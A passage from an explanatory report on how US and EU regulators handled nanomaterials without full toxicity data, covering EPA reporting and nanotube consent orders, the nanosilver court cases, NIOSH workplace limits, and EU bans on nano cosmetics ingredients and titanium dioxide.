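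Belgium, Denmark, Norway and Sweden later set up registers, largely on the French model but with exemptions for particular uses. The EU opened an observatory for nanomaterials in 2017 instead of a register. The European Chemicals Agency runs the observatory, which commissions two review studies a year on gaps in knowledge, according to the OECD's *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials and Advanced Materials* (2026). Its 2025 work included a study of how to detect carbon nanomaterials in the environment and in living tissue. Such studies help regulators understand the science, but they don't replace a requirement that each firm declare what it sells.

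### The American rule and its 90 notifications

EPA's rule covers firms that make, import or process a nanoscale form of a chemical already on the federal inventory. They normally report once for each form, 135 days before they start. The rule requires no annual update, so EPA cannot use it to follow production from year to year as France can.

The form lists about 40 physical and environmental properties, including particle size distribution, surface charge and porosity. It also includes the octanol–water ratio, which is meaningless for nanoparticles. Firms also report uses, production volumes, worker exposure and any information they have on health effects. They need only give what they know or can reasonably find out, and do not have to generate data.

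By May 2025 EPA had received 90 notifications, only one of them in the previous twelve months. Most were for metals or metal oxides. According to *Chemical-Specific Rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(a)*, which EPA prepared in 2024 to renew the reporting requirement, 37 manufacturers and processors had reported since 2017. Firms sent 27 reports from September 2020 to August 2023.

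Ninety is fewer than the 123 materials that firms reported in less than a year under the voluntary programme, but that programme also accepted nanotubes and other materials that the law treats as new chemicals. Under the rule, a firm that has notified EPA of a nanomaterial as a new chemical since 2005 does not have to report it again, and EPA has received almost 300 of those notices. The rule also exempts materials without "unique or novel properties", as well as some small firms. The count of ninety therefore covers only certain forms of older chemicals, and there could be far more nanomaterials on the American market even if every firm has complied with the law.

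The exemptions do not fully explain the low number, however, because EPA wrote them and still expected about 285 reports a year. In the renewal document it cut that estimate to nine, and attributed almost all of the reduction to replacing the expected number of reports with the number received. It did not explain why the original estimate was wrong. There may have been far fewer eligible materials than EPA thought, or firms may have decided too readily that their products had no novel properties, or may not have known about the rule. The American rule's coverage is unknown without an independent list of eligible materials or inspections of firms that had not reported.

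### Cost and secrecy

Companies had two main reasons to dislike compulsory reporting. It takes staff time, and it can expose commercial secrets. EPA estimates that a report takes about 107 hours of work and costs $7,667. That is a real expense for a start-up, but it is small beside the roughly $4.5 million per material implied by the 2009 estimate for full toxicity testing. When EPA consulted nine trade associations, companies and other organisations about the burden, two replied, and the agency described their comments as not substantive. By then, EPA expected only about five firms a year to report.

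In France the burden falls heavily on distributors, who depend on suppliers for their data. Some receive the supplier's report number so late that the ministry extended the 2025 deadline by a month. The number of firms reporting fell by about 52 a year between 2015 and 2021, and by about 28 a year between 2021 and 2025. If a demanding form drove companies away, the number should have fallen faster after 2022, so these figures don't support the fear that requiring better data would drive firms off the register. They are weak evidence, though, because other things changed too. ANSES had not yet consulted reporting firms about its 2025 proposals, some of which would add to their work, but said it needed to.

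The secrecy objection is stronger, since a competitor could learn a lot from a list of customers or a description of a particle's coating. California's officials asked firms for major customers and quantities, allowed them to claim trade secrets in writing, and planned to publish the rest. France went further and made most information confidential without a request from the firm. Drafts of the French order from 2011 lacked this provision, which appeared only in the final version. Because the default covers so much, firms rarely need to request more confidentiality. In 2025 they did so in 127 of 9,051 reports, nearly always to hide the chemical name.

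Officials can protect a trade secret from competitors and still share it with public health specialists. But only bodies named by decree can obtain R-Nano data, and in 2025 the list still left out occupational health services, which look after the workers most likely to inhale the particles. These services and several research institutes had asked for access. ANSES recommended adding them, and argued that officials should be able to publish aggregated figures that do not identify individual firms.

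### Powers to obtain toxicity data

None of the three schemes was likely to produce the toxicity studies whose absence had troubled EPA most in 2009. California did not require firms to do any. The wording of the state law was unclear, but its legislative history suggested that the department could not order health tests, according to *Calling All Nanotubes*, a Legal Planet blog post from the time of the first letters.

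France has a power that comes closer. Under the 2010 law, officials can require firms to give ANSES all available information on a nanomaterial's hazards and people's exposure to it, including unpublished results. The ministry confirmed in January 2026 that it had never used this power, even though firms had declared hundreds of thousands of tonnes of nanomaterials a year over thirteen rounds of annual reporting.

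Officials could easily have used the power to find out whether those data existed. They could have begun with a few substances that firms handled in large quantities or in dusty processes, and written only to the producers and importers at the top of the supply chain, whose names and addresses they already had.

EPA had more power over new chemicals, because it could set conditions before a firm began production. In late 2008, a few months before California sent its letters, the agency used this power to require limited testing by a company that had notified it of plans to make carbon nanotubes.

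## US approvals and workplace limits set without full toxicity data

The EPA used its authority over new chemicals to allow many nanomaterials onto the US market with precautions, before most questions about their toxicity had been answered. It took a similar approach to antibacterial silver, and a federal court overruled it twice. The recommended limit for nanotubes in workplace air depended on the smallest amount of dust an instrument could measure.

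### From a notice to a general rule

A firm that wants to make or import a chemical missing from the federal inventory must first send EPA a premanufacture notice. The firm must describe the substance, its intended uses and any expected releases, and submit any test results it has, but it does not have to run new tests. According to Denison in *EPA's Nano Consent Order, Part I*, it was not unusual in 2008 for a notice to contain no test data, even for a conventional chemical.

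EPA's staff then compare the substance with similar ones that scientists have studied. If they find that there is too little information for a reasoned evaluation, and that uncontrolled production may present an unreasonable risk, EPA can negotiate a consent order. The firm may go ahead under the order's conditions.

A consent order binds only the firm that signs it. Once that firm starts production, the substance joins the inventory, and a competitor could make it without filing a notice. EPA can still act by issuing a significant new use rule, so EDF's *EPA's Nano Consent Order, Part II* overstated the problem when it called the first review and the order essentially "EPA's only bite at the apple". The rule repeats the conditions in the order and defines any departure from them as a significant new use. A firm planning such a departure must notify EPA at least 90 days ahead, and EPA can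 prohibit or limit the plan. A competitor that keeps to the conditions does not have to notify anyone.

In 2008, EPA issued its first two significant new use rules for nanomaterials, covering specially treated silica and alumina particles. GAO reported that the rules count using the particles as a powder or without protective equipment as a significant new use.

By 2010 firms had sent EPA more than 90 premanufacture notices for nanomaterials, about 20 of which requested an exemption from full review because volumes or exposures would be low. EPA later told the OECD that it had received almost 300 notices since January 2005, for materials including nanotubes, fullerenes, quantum dots and semiconducting nanoparticles (summarised in Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on TSCA Developments Regarding Nanomaterials*). In May 2025 EPA was still reviewing six notices,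 four for multi-walled nanotubes and two for graphene, which is carbon in sheets one atom thick.

EPA told the OECD that its data on nanomaterials were limited, and that its orders and rules therefore contained three kinds of restriction. Firms must give workers protective equipment, may not release the material to surface water or directly to the air, and may sell it only for the uses described in the notice. All three reduce exposure, which EPA could limit without knowing the hazard.

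They also place a fairly light burden on the applicant, since a firm can usually accept a rule that holds it to its own stated plans. Outsiders have more trouble following the system. *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on U.S. Developments* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025) notes that a firm's confidentiality claims can prevent EPA from revealing that a rule concerns a nanoscale material.

### The gap between new and existing chemicals

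EPA classifies chemicals by molecular identity rather than particle size, so a nanoscale version of a chemical already on the inventory does not go through this review. Titanium dioxide made at 20 nanometres, for example, counts as the same chemical that firms have sold in paint for decades.

EPA announced in 2009 that it would close the gap by declaring nanoscale versions of listed chemicals to be significant new uses. People GAO interviewed said this would be difficult because many of these materials were already on sale, so their uses were no longer new. The rule EPA eventually issued in 2017 only required firms to report on the materials.

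EPA could also order tests on existing chemicals, and in 2010 it planned to require health data on 15 to 20 nanomaterials, including nanotubes and nanoclays. To do so, it had to find either that a material might present an unreasonable risk, or that firms made it in substantial quantities and people or the environment were substantially exposed. GAO expected this to be difficult because scientists knew little about the risks and firms made many of the materials in small amounts.

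So a lack of data helped EPA restrict a new chemical but hindered it from ordering tests on an existing one. The legal wording is similar in both cases, since each refers to what "may present" an unreasonable risk. The bigger difference is that the maker of a new chemical cannot sell it until EPA finishes its review, and so has good reason to sign an order. The maker of an existing chemical can keep selling it while EPA drafts and defends a rule.

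### A nanotube order in detail

In 2008 EPA published a redacted consent order for a type of multi-walled carbon nanotube intended for electronics and polymer composites. Technology Law Source's *EPA Consent Order for Multiwalled Carbon Nanotubes* (2008) traced it to Thomas Swan, a British company that had just announced such an order. The applicant had sent no test data, and EPA wrote that it was "unable to determine the potential for human health effects". EPA based its concern about lung damage on tests of other nanotubes and other dusts that dissolve poorly.

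EPA's *Proposed Significant New Use Rules on Certain Chemical Substances* (2009) sets out the main conditions. Workers who might breathe the dust had to wear a full-face respirator with a high-efficiency cartridge, and gloves and clothing that nanotubes could not penetrate. The company could not make any "predictable or purposeful" release into US waters. Denison adds that the company could supply the nanotubes only to customers who accepted the same use restrictions and worker protections. It also had to send EPA a one-gram sample and, within six months of starting full production, a detailed description of the tubes, including their diameter, surface area and tendency to clump.

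The order also required a toxicity study in which rats would inhale the nanotubes for 90 days. Scientists would then observe the rats for up to three more months and check cells and fluid washed from their lungs for signs of damage. The company could begin selling before doing the study, but it had to deliver the results at least 14 weeks before its total production reached a set weight or a set period ran out, whichever came first.

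EPA redacted both the production cap, set by weight, and the time limit. Denison found that the time limit did not start until two years after the order was signed. If the limit was two years, the study might not have been due until almost four years after signing, unless production reached the cap sooner.

The company could also get around the cap in several ways. If EPA judged the results equivocal, the company could expand production anyway. If EPA judged them invalid and there was too little time to repeat the study, the company could exceed the cap and send a new study "within a reasonable period of time". If the results showed a risk, EPA could impose new conditions but did not have to, and the company could carry on during a written dispute. Denison, a critic of the agency, later added that most of this was standard language in EPA's orders for all new chemicals. It was therefore less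 of a special favour to nanotubes, but it suited them poorly because their test methods were still unsettled, which made equivocal and invalid results more likely than usual.

The order dealt inconsistently with missing data. EPA cited its lack of health data as grounds for restrictions, but said it expected no significant environmental effects, even though it had less data on those. EPA had changed its position on environmental effects by the time it issued the final rule, *Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes and Single-Walled Carbon Nanotubes; Significant New Use Rules* (2010). There it cited gill damage and liver-cell injuries in fish exposed to single-walled nanotubes at 100 parts per billion, and it gave the lack of data on where nanotubes go after release as a reason for concern.

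One commenter objected to the ban on releases to water. The commenter argued that no filter removes everything, so even a well-designed plant would release a predictable trace, and that there was no evidence such traces did harm. EPA replied that it did not mean to stop every molecule, but that filtered waste water did count as a predictable release. It offered to consider an acceptable level once it had data on the toxicity, exposure and fate of the particular nanotube. Neither applicant had identified any such release in its notice, so the ban probably had little effect on them at first. A later producer that needed to discharge waste water would have had to supply the data or dispose of the water another way.

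EPA took more than a year to complete the rule. It first issued the rule in June 2009 by a fast procedure, withdrew it in August after receiving notice of adverse comments, proposed it again in November and finalized it in September 2010. To discourage firms from starting a restricted use in the meantime, EPA counted any use that began after the November proposal as new.

The rule covered only two nanotube products, one multi-walled and one single-walled. The structural details that distinguished them from other nanotubes were confidential, so a competitor that was unsure whether its own product was covered had to ask EPA. GAO reported that no manufacturer had managed to show that its nanotubes were chemically identical to another's, so EPA treated every maker's nanotubes as a separate substance. Each maker therefore needed its own notice, and the agency could not settle on one set of conditions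 for all carbon nanotubes. But this approach did make EPA look at each product, which was sensible when length and thickness could determine the hazard.

### Restrictions without the studies

Because both triggers are redacted, nobody outside EPA and the company can tell from the order when the inhalation study was due, or whether production ever reached the point that required it. A conditional approval like this is hard for the public to check, because a missing study could mean either that the company broke the order or that it never made enough nanotubes to need the study.

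EPA did receive some nanotube lung studies under a US law that requires companies to tell it promptly if they learn that a chemical may present a substantial risk. The Environmental Defense Fund (2008) listed three such notices on carbon nanotubes. DuPont reported in 2003 on rats given a single dose directly into the windpipe. Arkema reported in March 2008 on five days of inhalation, and BASF in August 2008 on 90 days. BASF's study was about as long as the one EPA was asking for in its consent order, but it tested BASF's material, and EPA was treating each maker's nanotubes as different.

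EPA offered to waive the test for the 2008 applicant if a group of companies agreed to test a representative set of multi-walled nanotubes. That would have saved money and used fewer animals, but its value would have depended on whether a few nanotubes could represent the rest, which nobody knew.

In at least one later case, EPA did not require the tests. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Publishes SNUR for MWCNTs (Generic)* describes an order for multi-walled nanotubes in which EPA named five studies that would help it judge the hazard, including a 90-day and a two-year inhalation study. EPA let the company decide whether to do any of them. The restrictions stay in force in the meantime, so a company has a reason to pay for data only if it wants to sell more widely. If it is content with a narrow industrial use, its nanotubes can remain on the market for years, under controls, without anyone learning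 how toxic they are.

### The nanosilver pesticides

Silver kills microbes, and American law treats a product sold for that purpose as a pesticide, even when it is part of a shower curtain or a sports shirt. A firm must register a pesticide with EPA before selling it, which normally requires full safety data. In the 1970s, Congress created an exception for new active ingredients. EPA may grant a conditional registration if the firm has not yet had time to produce the data, if use in the meantime will not cause unreasonable harm to the environment, and if that use is in the public interest. The provision's sponsor, Senator Leahy, said it was for "the truly exceptional case".

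EPA's guidelines did not require applicants to say whether a pesticide contained nanomaterials, and officials told GAO that since 2007 they had registered at least one pesticide without knowing that it contained them. Environmental and consumer groups had found 260 products on sale that were marketed as containing nanosilver, and the groups said none was registered. In 2009 EPA's scientific advisers recommended treating nanosilver separately from conventional silver because the particles could carry silver ions directly to tissues and into cells. They also warned against assuming that one nanosilver product was as safe as another.

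In December 2011 EPA conditionally registered AGS-20, HeiQ Materials' nanosilver powder for textiles. According to the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, HeiQ could sell the powder for four years and had to supply data on its toxicity to people and aquatic life. NRDC sued EPA in early 2012.

The case depended on the margin of exposure, which is the dose that caused no harm in tests divided by the dose people are expected to receive. If animals tolerate 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight and a child takes in 0.001, the margin is 1,000. A large margin allows for differences between animals and people and for gaps in the data. EPA set its target for AGS-20 at 1,000. It then calculated a margin of exactly 1,000 for a three-year-old's combined exposure through the mouth and skin from chewing and wearing treated fabric, according to Midpage's *Natural Resources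 Defense Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2013). EPA concluded that there was no risk concern.

In November 2013 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that EPA had broken its own rule, which called for measures to reduce the risk when an assessment produced that result. The court cancelled only the part of EPA's decision that dealt with this exposure from surface-coated textiles, according to Bergeson & Campbell. It rejected NRDC's other arguments, holding that EPA could base its assessment on a toddler instead of an infant and leave out nanosilver from other products, according to Justia's *NRDC v. EPA* (2013).

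The second case concerned NSPW, a liquid nanosilver preservative for plastics and textiles. Its maker, Nanosilva, applied in 2009, and EPA granted a four-year conditional registration in May 2015. The agency found that registration was in the public interest because NSPW used and released less silver than conventional silver preservatives, and so had the "potential" to reduce the amount of silver reaching the environment.

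The Ninth Circuit cancelled the whole registration in May 2017. Judge Melloy (2017), in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, accepted that NSPW used and released less silver. He faulted EPA for assuming, without evidence, that manufacturers would replace conventional silver with NSPW and would not add NSPW to many products that previously contained no silver.

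Suppose, for illustration, that 40 out of 100 products contain 10 units of conventional silver each, 400 units in all, and that NSPW needs only 1 unit per product. If all 40 manufacturers switch, the total falls to 40 units. If none switch and the makers of the other 60 products add NSPW, the total rises to 460. One switch would offset nine new uses, so EPA's prediction may well have been right. But EPA had gathered no evidence for it, even though another nanosilver product had been registered since 2011 and, as Melloy noted, data on how manufacturers had adopted that product would have helped.

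Under the statute, EPA could wait for data on nanosilver's long-term risk, but it needed evidence of the public benefit before it granted the registration. The court did not find that nanosilver was unsafe. It deferred to EPA's calculation that nanosilver in plastics would have to be 5 to 53 times more toxic than conventional silver to raise a concern. It also let EPA compare the products by the mass of silver they contained, although the agency acknowledged a continuing debate over whether particle number or surface area would be a better measure.

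EPA could have avoided both defeats without any new toxicology. It only had to apply its own threshold in the first case and study a market in the second. Nanosilva was to produce data in return for early sales, but the 2017 ruling ended that four-year arrangement after two years.

### A workplace limit set by the instrument

EPA's nanotube rule specified respirators but set no limit on the concentration of nanotubes in the air. In late 2010, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research body that recommends workplace limits but cannot enforce them, proposed a limit in *Occupational Exposure to Carbon Nanotubes and Nanofibers*, a draft for peer review. There were no published studies of harm to workers from nanotubes, so the draft relied on experiments with rats and mice.

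NIOSH estimated the doses at which inflammation and early scarring began to appear in the animals' lungs. It converted these to human doses by comparing the surface area of animal and human alveoli, the air sacs where the lung absorbs oxygen. Then it calculated the concentration in air that would deliver such a dose to someone who worked 40 hours a week for 45 years.

The results pointed to a limit too low to measure reliably. The recommended method for measuring airborne nanotubes was to collect dust on a filter and determine the mass of elemental carbon in it. On a cautious estimate, the lowest concentration this method could measure accurately was 7 micrograms per cubic metre. NIOSH estimated that more than 10 per cent of workers exposed to that concentration over a full working life might develop early-stage lung scarring as a result. It still proposed 7 micrograms as the limit, and advised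 employers to keep concentrations as far below it as they could. It also acknowledged that early scarring of the kind seen in the animals might not impair a worker's breathing.

In April 2013 NIOSH lowered the recommended limit to 1 microgram, which it called "the lowest airborne concentration that can be accurately measured" (NIOSH, 2013). It cited the health risks and "ongoing improvements in sampling and analytical methodologies" (quoted in Occupational Health & Safety, *NIOSH Recommends Lower REL for Carbon Nanomaterials*, 2013). The draft had already described the health risks, so better measurement probably explains much of the change.

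NIOSH had not shown either level to be safe. If risk fell in proportion to exposure, a seventh of the old limit would still leave more than one worker in a hundred with early scarring. In *Current Intelligence Bulletin 65* (2013), NIOSH acknowledged some remaining risk at 1 microgram, and uncertainty about whether some nanotubes cause cancer. The limit is also based on mass, although NIOSH had conceded in the draft that a count of fibres of particular dimensions might predict disease better. Two workshops could both measure 1 microgram, even if one had long, stiff nanotubes in the air and the other had short ones.

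A later study by the government's National Toxicology Program found no adverse effects in animals from one long, thin nanotube at 0.3 milligrams per cubic metre, according to National Law Review's *NTP Publishes Technical Report on Toxicity Studies*. That is 300 times the NIOSH limit, but the study doesn't show that the limit is 300 times too strict. It covered a single product, and a limit for workers has to allow for decades of exposure and for people more sensitive than laboratory animals.

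There was still a good case for setting the limit at a level instruments could measure. An employer can use such a limit to find a leaking machine or check that new ventilation works, but could do neither with a limit of 0.01 micrograms, which was too low for any instrument to measure. Managers may, however, read a result below the limit as proof that the air is safe. NIOSH advised employers who met the limit to keep reducing exposure as much as possible.

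## European precautionary defaults, 2009 to 2026

EPA's consent orders let a firm sell a nanomaterial under controls while its toxicity was still uncertain. Some EU laws allow officials to go further and prohibit a product because nobody has shown it to be safe. The EU has used such powers against twelve nanoscale ingredients in cosmetics and against titanium dioxide in food. It also labelled certain titanium dioxide powders a suspected cause of cancer. That label required evidence of harm, and the EU's courts struck it down.

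### What precaution requires

The EU treaties make the precautionary principle a basis of environmental policy, and EU courts apply it to public health as well. The European Commission's *Request for a scientific advice on the safety of nanomaterials in cosmetics*, from early 2020, explains that the principle allows officials to restrict something even if they cannot be certain that a risk exists or how large it is. But the risk must be "more than hypothetical", and they must base their decision on as thorough a scientific assessment as possible.

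A regulator therefore still needs some reason to suspect harm, although the principle reduces the amount of evidence required. A lack of data would be a weak reason on its own, because almost every new product has gaps in its data.

A precautionary default also affects who pays for the missing data. Suppose a face cream would earn its maker €2 million, safety tests would cost €500,000, and the tests would have a four-in-five chance of showing the cream to be safe. If the law allows the cream until someone proves harm, the maker earns €2 million without testing but can expect only €1.1 million with testing (four-fifths of €2 million, minus the cost of the tests). If the law instead bans the cream until someone shows it to be safe, the maker earns nothing without testing and can still expect €1.1 million with it, so it has a reason to pay for the tests.

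The result is different for a product with small sales. If the cream would earn only €500,000, the maker can expect to lose €100,000 by testing it, so under the ban the maker will drop the cream even though it is probably safe.

### Notice, label and review in cosmetics

The EU's 2009 Cosmetics Regulation defines nanomaterials more narrowly than some other EU laws do. The definition covers intentionally manufactured materials between 1 and 100 nanometres that do not dissolve or break down in the body. Silver and carbon particles can qualify, but liposomes, tiny fatty capsules that the body breaks down, do not.

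Manufacturers must notify the Commission of every cosmetic before they sell it. If the product contains a nanomaterial, they must also send detailed information on that material six months before sale, and print "nano" in brackets after its name in the ingredient list. If the Commission has concerns about the material, it must promptly request an opinion from the Scientific Committee on Consumer Safety (SCCS), a group of independent scientists. Stricter rules apply to colourants, preservatives and ultraviolet filters, which manufacturers may use only if they are on official lists.

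For other nanomaterials, the manufacturer can start selling at the end of the six months without the Commission's approval, unless the Commission has restricted the ingredient. The default is therefore permission, with notice and a label. Article 16(6) lets the Commission ban or limit an ingredient that poses a potential risk to people's health, and this power extends to cases of "insufficient data".

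Officials could not have sent every product to the committee. By the Commission's count in 2021, summarised by Bergeson & Campbell, companies were putting about ten new cosmetics containing nanomaterials on the market every day, or more than 3,600 a year, out of roughly 800 cosmetics notified daily.

### Colloidal silver, from notification to prohibition

Colloidal silver consists of silver particles suspended in water. Companies used it in toothpaste and skin care products, and sent the Commission 63 notifications of cosmetics containing it in nanoscale form. The Commission was concerned that the particles might be absorbed and enter cells, according to JD Supra. It gave interested parties 12 weeks, until 30 June 2015, to send safety data.

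SCCS's *Opinion on Colloidal Silver (nano)* (2018) reports that nine applicants sent files on five silver liquids, and three more later sent information on one of them. The committee found "hardly any data" on the particles' physical properties or from toxicity experiments, and asked for more. Some applicants replied, but much of what they sent was about how well silver kills microbes, which was irrelevant to consumer safety.

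Some of the figures were also implausible. Applicants reported that one liquid, sold as Silver Water nano-TECH, consisted mostly of particles 3 to 5 nanometres across, with a surface area of 1 square metre per gram. The committee thought the surface area was wrong, and a rough calculation supports that view. Silver has a density of about 10.5 grams per cubic centimetre, so solid silver spheres 4 nanometres across would have a surface area of about 140 square metres per gram. A surface area of 1 square metre per gram would fit spheres nearly 600 nanometres across.

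Another applicant measured 35.3 parts per million of silver in its product, of which 28.2 were dissolved silver ions. Only about a fifth of the silver was in nanoparticles, so testing the liquid for toxicity would mainly have measured the effects of dissolved silver. The committee wanted the same breakdown for every product.

Cost does not fully explain the lack of data. Seven of the applicants appeared to be selling the same liquid and could have shared the cost of one set of tests, but they sent largely overlapping documents instead.

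In October 2018 the committee concluded that it could not say whether colloidal silver was safe, because of "a number of major data gaps". SCCS (2018) had reached a similar conclusion that June about three nanoscale forms of styrene/acrylates copolymer, a plastic used in products that stay on the skin.

The Commission decided at this point that it could not ban the two materials, even though Article 16(6) mentions insufficient data. It explained in its 2020 request that the data were insufficient, but that it was "not in a position to take potential regulatory measures" because the committee had neither established nor excluded a potential risk.

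Under this interpretation, companies benefited from sending very little. A thorough file might have revealed a risk and led to a ban, but a nearly empty one led to no decision, so the product stayed on sale. As in the face cream example, companies were still better off not testing.

To get around the problem, the Commission asked the committee to search the published scientific literature for signs of a potential risk, regardless of what the applicants had submitted. In effect, this gave public scientists part of the work that the applicants had not done. The Commission suggested checking whether particles could be absorbed through the skin or lungs, whether they released ions, and whether the nanoscale form had harmful effects of its own.

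The committee reported in January 2021. It considered factors including particle size, how well the particles dissolve and how long they persist, according to JD Supra. For colloidal silver and the copolymers, it found a basis for concern that the materials could pose a health risk to consumers. Later that year it issued opinions on nanoscale copper, gold and platinum. Essential information was missing, so it could not complete a safety assessment for any of the three, but it gave reasons for concern about all of them. Copper particles, for example, might enter the body and build up in the liver and spleen.

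The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/858* (2024) bans twelve nanoscale ingredients: colloidal silver, two copolymers, and various forms of copper, gold and platinum. The Commission reasoned that there was too little data to assess their safety and "therefore, a potential risk to human health". It had thought a similar argument inadequate in 2020, but now it also had the committee's specific reasons for concern.

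| Date | Step for colloidal silver |
|---|---|
| June 2015 | Deadline for companies to send safety data |
| October 2018 | SCCS cannot reach a conclusion on safety |
| February 2020 | SCCS accepts the request to look for a potential risk |
| January 2021 | SCCS finds a basis for concern |
| March 2024 | The Commission adopts the ban |
| February 2025 | Companies must stop placing products on the market |
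| November 2025 | Shops must stop selling existing stock |

The Commission adopted the ban almost nine years after the data deadline and nearly five and a half years after the committee said it could not establish safety. Sales remained legal for another year and a half. Missing science does not explain the three years after January 2021. The Commission may have waited to deal with several materials together, since the same regulation relies on a March 2023 committee opinion on another ingredient.

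The default eventually made producers bear the consequences of missing data. Until then, companies could sell products they had not shown to be safe, and consumers bore the risk.

### The end of the six-month wait

In July 2025, while shops were still selling their last stocks of colloidal silver cosmetics, the European Commission proposed abolishing the separate advance notification for nanomaterials in cosmetics. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) presents this as a way to reduce paperwork, because companies already notify every cosmetic before sale. About 226 people had attended an online meeting on the cosmetics rules, and the Commission reported that the "vast majority" of stakeholders considered the advance notification a disproportionate burden.

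Little evidence supported the change. Because of the urgency, the Commission did not prepare a full impact assessment. Its summary of expected savings included figures for chemical labels and fertilisers but none for cosmetics. The Commission expected no harm to health, although the nanomaterial notification contained detailed data that the ordinary notification did not.

The Council, which represents national governments, restored the duty to notify in its negotiating position at the end of 2025. The European Parliament's environment committee did the same in April 2026. The National Law Review's *Chemicals Omnibus VI* (2026), written by a law firm that preferred the Commission's version, called the wider chemicals package the only case so far in which governments and the main parliamentary groups had strongly resisted the EU's current simplification programme. The argument was mostly about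 carcinogens in cosmetics and less about nanomaterials. Industry groups complained that the Council risked bringing back "unnecessary red tape", according to Personal Care Insights' *Industry associations push back against “unworkable” EU Council Omnibus position*.

Negotiators reached a compromise in June 2026. Companies must still notify the Commission of cosmetics containing nanomaterials before selling them, but no longer six months in advance, according to the European Parliament's *Chemicals*. Cosmetics Europe, the industry's main association, welcomed the agreement.

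Parliament approved the compromise on 22 October 2026 by 477 votes to 59, with 41 abstentions, according to Premium Beauty News' *EU* (2026). The Council approved it in November, and officials planned to publish the regulation before the end of the year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026). It will enter into force 20 days after publication.

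Dropping the wait will probably make less difference than it seems. The committee normally has six months to give an opinion, so even an opinion requested on the day of notification would have arrived after the waiting period ended. For colloidal silver, the committee gave its opinion more than three years after the data deadline. The wait also did little to encourage testing, because a company with excellent data had to wait as long as one with almost none.

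Still, the six months gave officials time to look at an unfamiliar ingredient before anyone used it, and to ask questions while the company was keen to start selling. Under the new rule, a company could notify a product shortly before sale. For most nanomaterials, the duty will work much like a register of products already on the market or about to reach it. The Commission keeps its power to ban an ingredient afterwards.

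### Titanium dioxide in food

Food additives have a much stronger default. Manufacturers may use only additives on an EU list of approved substances, and a substance can stay on that list only if it is safe at the proposed level of use. Titanium dioxide was on the list for decades as E171, a white pigment used in sweets, icing and chewing gum. Some of its particles are smaller than 100 nanometres.

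In May 2021 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food, concluded that it could no longer consider E171 safe. The body absorbs little of the pigment, but the particles can accumulate, and EFSA could not rule out that they damage DNA. Toxicologists usually set a safe daily intake by finding a dose that causes no harm and applying a safety margin. For a substance that damages DNA directly, there may be no such dose, so EFSA did not set a safe intake. The Commission banned E171 in January 2022 and gave manufacturers six months to phase it out.

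EFSA had not shown that E171 causes cancer or damages the DNA of people who eat it. Other expert bodies reviewed much of the same evidence and reached a different conclusion. In 2022 Health Canada found no conclusive evidence that E171 was a concern for human health. In 2023 the joint expert committee on food additives run by the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization kept its long-standing position that E171 did not need a numerical intake limit.

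The disagreement was partly about which particles the studies had tested. Some scientists used pure nanoparticles or broke up clumps before giving the material to animals or cells. E171 contains many larger particles and usually reaches the gut clumped together and mixed with food. Health Canada gave less weight to studies whose material did not resemble the additive. EFSA was less willing to set such studies aside, because E171 does contain some nanoparticles. Both positions are reasonable, but Health Canada was asking whether there was good evidence that the additive was harmful, while EFSA was asking whether it could still confirm that the additive was safe.

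The Commission banned E171 about eight months after EFSA's conclusion, but took nearly five and a half years to ban colloidal silver after the SCCS had failed to reach a conclusion. EFSA had identified a particular danger, damage to DNA, whereas the SCCS had identified none for silver in 2018. The law also made a difference, because E171 lost its legal basis once the EU's advisers could no longer confirm that it was safe, while in cosmetics the Commission still had to establish a potential risk.

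### Titanium dioxide powder and the cancer label

The dispute over titanium dioxide powder was about a different kind of decision, hazard classification. Under EU rules, officials classify a substance's hazards, and suppliers must then put matching warnings on it. In 2016 the French agency ANSES proposed classifying titanium dioxide as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. In 2017 the European Chemicals Agency's Committee for Risk Assessment supported a weaker category, suspected carcinogen, which the Commission adopted in 2019.

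The label applied to powders in which at least 1 per cent of the material was particles 10 micrometres across or smaller. That size limit is a hundred times the usual upper limit for a nanomaterial, so the rule was not specific to nanomaterials. The courts still decided the case on clumping, one of the problems that had made nanomaterials hard to test.

The dispute over the label depended heavily on the Heinrich study, in which rats developed lung tumours after breathing very fine titanium dioxide for two years. Opponents of the label suspected that the rats had inhaled too much dust. The lung's macrophages clear dust more slowly when they are full, so dust builds up, and the resulting inflammation can lead to tumours in rats even if the dust is not especially toxic. Toxicologists call this lung overload. If the overload was extreme, the tumours might be weak evidence about the toxicity of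 titanium dioxide itself or the risk to people exposed to much less of it.

To judge how severe the overload was, the risk committee used a method called the Morrow calculation. Its basic idea is that a macrophage slows down because of the volume of the particles inside it. Scientists usually know the mass of dust in the lungs, so they need a density to work out its volume:

volume = mass ÷ density

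The committee used a standard density for titanium dioxide particles. But very fine particles form clumps with gaps in them. If half of each clump is empty space, its density is half that of the solid, and the same mass of dust takes up twice the volume.

This could change whether the lungs are judged to be overloaded. Morrow proposed that clearance begins to slow when particles fill about 6 per cent of a macrophage. Suppose the standard density gives a figure of 5 per cent, so the lungs would appear to be working normally. If the clumps are half empty, the true figure is 10 per cent and the lungs are already overloaded.

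Manufacturers, importers and users of titanium dioxide challenged the label in the EU's General Court. In November 2022 the court annulled it, finding that the Commission had made a "manifest error" in accepting the study as reliable enough for the classification. The court also found that the Commission had not shown that titanium dioxide has an intrinsic property of causing cancer.

France and the Commission appealed. In February 2025 an Advocate General, an independent adviser whose opinions do not bind the Court of Justice, recommended overturning the General Court's decision (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025, *European Court of Justice Upholds Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling*). The Court of Justice instead dismissed the appeals on 1 August 2025.

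The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025) explains that the General Court exceeded its role by deciding for itself a scientific question, whether the committee's density figure was appropriate given the clumping. But the General Court was entitled to find that the committee had not taken all the relevant factors into account, and this was enough to annul the label.

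Under this ruling, judges may check whether experts considered clumping, but may not choose the density the experts should have used. The line is sensible but hard to apply, because a judge has to understand some of the science to know that clumping was relevant. The lesson for regulators is to record why they chose each important assumption and how the result would change under a different one. The committee might have kept the same classification if it had tried several densities and explained its choice.

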